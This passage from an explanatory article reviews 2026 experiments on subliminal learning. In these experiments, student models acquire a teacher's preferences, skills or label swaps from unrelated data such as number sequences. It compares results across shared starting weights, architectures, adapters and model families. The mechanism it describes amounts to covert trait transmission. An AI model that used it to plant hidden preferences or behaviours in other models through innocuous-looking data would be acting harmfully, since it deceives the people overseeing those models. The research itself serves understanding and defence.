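Li and colleagues measured the difference in a network with one hidden layer. Students with the teacher's starting weights reached 75.2% accuracy on digits, compared with 9.5%, no better than chance, for students with other starting weights. When the student could change only the weights of its extra outputs, it also scored at chance. When it could change only the earlier layers, as in the example with w, it reached 73.1%. The information therefore passes through the layers that the digit outputs and extra outputs share.

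The argument guarantees only the first step, since J changes as the student's weights move. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tracked the later steps in 100 training runs. On average, 78% of the updates that matched the extra outputs also pointed towards better digit classification. The alignment was very slight, with an average cosine of 0.0075 between the two directions, but its effect accumulated and the student reached 55.3% accuracy. When the researchers removed the shared component from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

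### Architecture and training method still matter

Shared starting weights don't guarantee transfer. In another experiment, Zhang and Chen trained a network to classify MNIST digits and clothes from Fashion-MNIST. They trained a copy further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped, and used it as the teacher. The student started from the original network and learned to match only the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits.

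Zhang and Chen then compared how often the student and the teacher confused trousers with sandals. The student's rate was about 0.41 times the teacher's in a narrow fully connected network and close to zero in two small convolutional networks. In a simulated quantum circuit trained the same way, it was 0.95 times the teacher's. They attribute the differences to how much of the weight change for clothes also affects the digit outputs. In the convolutional networks, that change hardly affected the digit outputs, so the student had almost nothing to copy. Architecture therefore made a large difference even though every student had ideal starting weights.

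The training method can have an equally large effect. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. When they trained all the weights, the student named cats 3% of the time. They also trained students with a low-rank adapter, which allows each weight matrix to change in only a few directions. When they limited the adapter to one direction, the student named cats 87% of the time.

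Adapters with 256 directions barely acquired the preference from 10,000 sequences, but with a penalty on large weight changes they acquired it about as strongly as an unpenalised adapter with eight directions, or more so. Adding new sequences also helped, but repeating a small set did not. Feng and colleagues suggest that all these restrictions favour simpler solutions, which express the teacher's preference more strongly. If they had used only one training recipe, they could have concluded that this model doesn't learn subliminally at all.

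### Do the starting weights have to match?

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (August 2026), Hadley and Gultepe argue that subliminal learning depends on the starting weights. In their account, an instruction to love owls changes the numbers a model generates through accidental connections in its weights rather than through anything it has learned about owls. A student model trained on those numbers can pick up the preference for owls only if it has the same connections, which in their view requires the same starting weights.

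Hadley and Gultepe tested part of this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If meaningful associations carried the preference, noise should weaken the effect. Instead, it became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. This supports the idea that accidental structure matters. But teacher and student always started from the same weights, so the experiment could not show whether that is necessary. They also acknowledge that they tried only one version of the noise test and that it may not reveal the cause of the effect in the original models.

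In October, Dubiński and colleagues reported a failed transfer between model families. They trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters in a text, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student from the same base model improved from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when the researchers trained only the attention layers of both teacher and student. A student from another family, Nemotron-3-Nano, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student trained on answers from the original Qwen model.

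Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested far more combinations in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, published the same month. They used small language models from the Pythia and OLMo families, some of which differ only in their starting weights or training text. The table gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives the median percentage-point increase in the probability of naming the animal among those students.

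| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
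| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia with 160 million and 410 million weights | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the lowest share is well above chance. Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 students beat every control, while by chance more than 229 would do so only one time in twenty. Matching starting weights are therefore not necessary. This is consistent with the gradient argument, which shows that shared weights are enough for a first step in the right direction but doesn't rule out other routes. However, it contradicts Hadley and Gultepe's stronger claim.

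In the table, the median increase was 35.3 points between copies of one Pythia model but 0.8 between models with different starting weights and data order. In Pythia, sharing the starting weights helped more than sharing the data order, but in OLMo, sharing the training text helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights. Tang and colleagues caution that the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, though they did not see this problem in OLMo.

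Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers one explanation, which treats the teacher's preference as a direction in its activations that is partly specific to that model. Pushing a model along its own direction for a trait reliably made its own trait-influenced text more predictable to it, but the effect was less reliable with another model's text.

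The failed transfer to Nemotron is compatible with these results, because it covers one pair of models and one skill. A skill such as counting letters may also be harder to pass on than a liking for an animal. Pythia and OLMo have similar tokenizers, the programs that split text into the units a model processes, and transfer may work less well between models whose tokenizers are less similar. Pythia and OLMo are also both transformers, so their architectures differ less than those of the image models.

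Some models work better as teachers than as students, or the reverse. Tang and colleagues trained teachers and students from checkpoints at different stages of Pythia's original training. Numbers from a teacher taken at step 85,000 had more effect on students from later stages than on a student from the same stage. When transfer between two models fails, the cause can therefore be a weak teacher, a weak student or a poor match between them.

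### How the signal differs from a feature of natural data

A feature's usefulness in the 2019 sense depends only on the data, but the numbers in subliminal learning predict a preference for owls only because a particular teacher produced them. If Hadley and Gultepe are right about the accidental connections, a teacher with different weights could produce different numbers for the same preference, and similar preferences, such as for lions and tigers, could lead to quite different numbers.

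The signal may not be entirely accidental, though. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number appeared as often as before. When the teacher and student were copies of the same model, the random lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Models trained on similar text might have learned some of the same associations with particular numbers, which could explain part of the transfer between them.

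Adversarial perturbations for ordinary image classifiers depend much less on shared starting weights. In the 2019 relabelling experiments, networks with their own random starting weights could learn the true classes from a ResNet-50's perturbations, whereas a student in the MNIST experiment with its own starting weights learned nothing about digits. The ResNet-50's perturbations must therefore contain class information that a network can use without sharing the ResNet-50's weights.

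Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations may be closer to a subliminal signal, because they fooled one ResNet-18, but a new one trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes. Training a student on them from the source network's starting weights would test this. If that student learned the true classes, the perturbations would contain information that only networks that start from those weights can learn from.

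Dubiński and colleagues' experiment also shows why failed transfer is weak evidence about what an architecture can learn. Nemotron gained nothing from the Qwen teacher's answers, but it reached 80.9% after direct training on letter counting.
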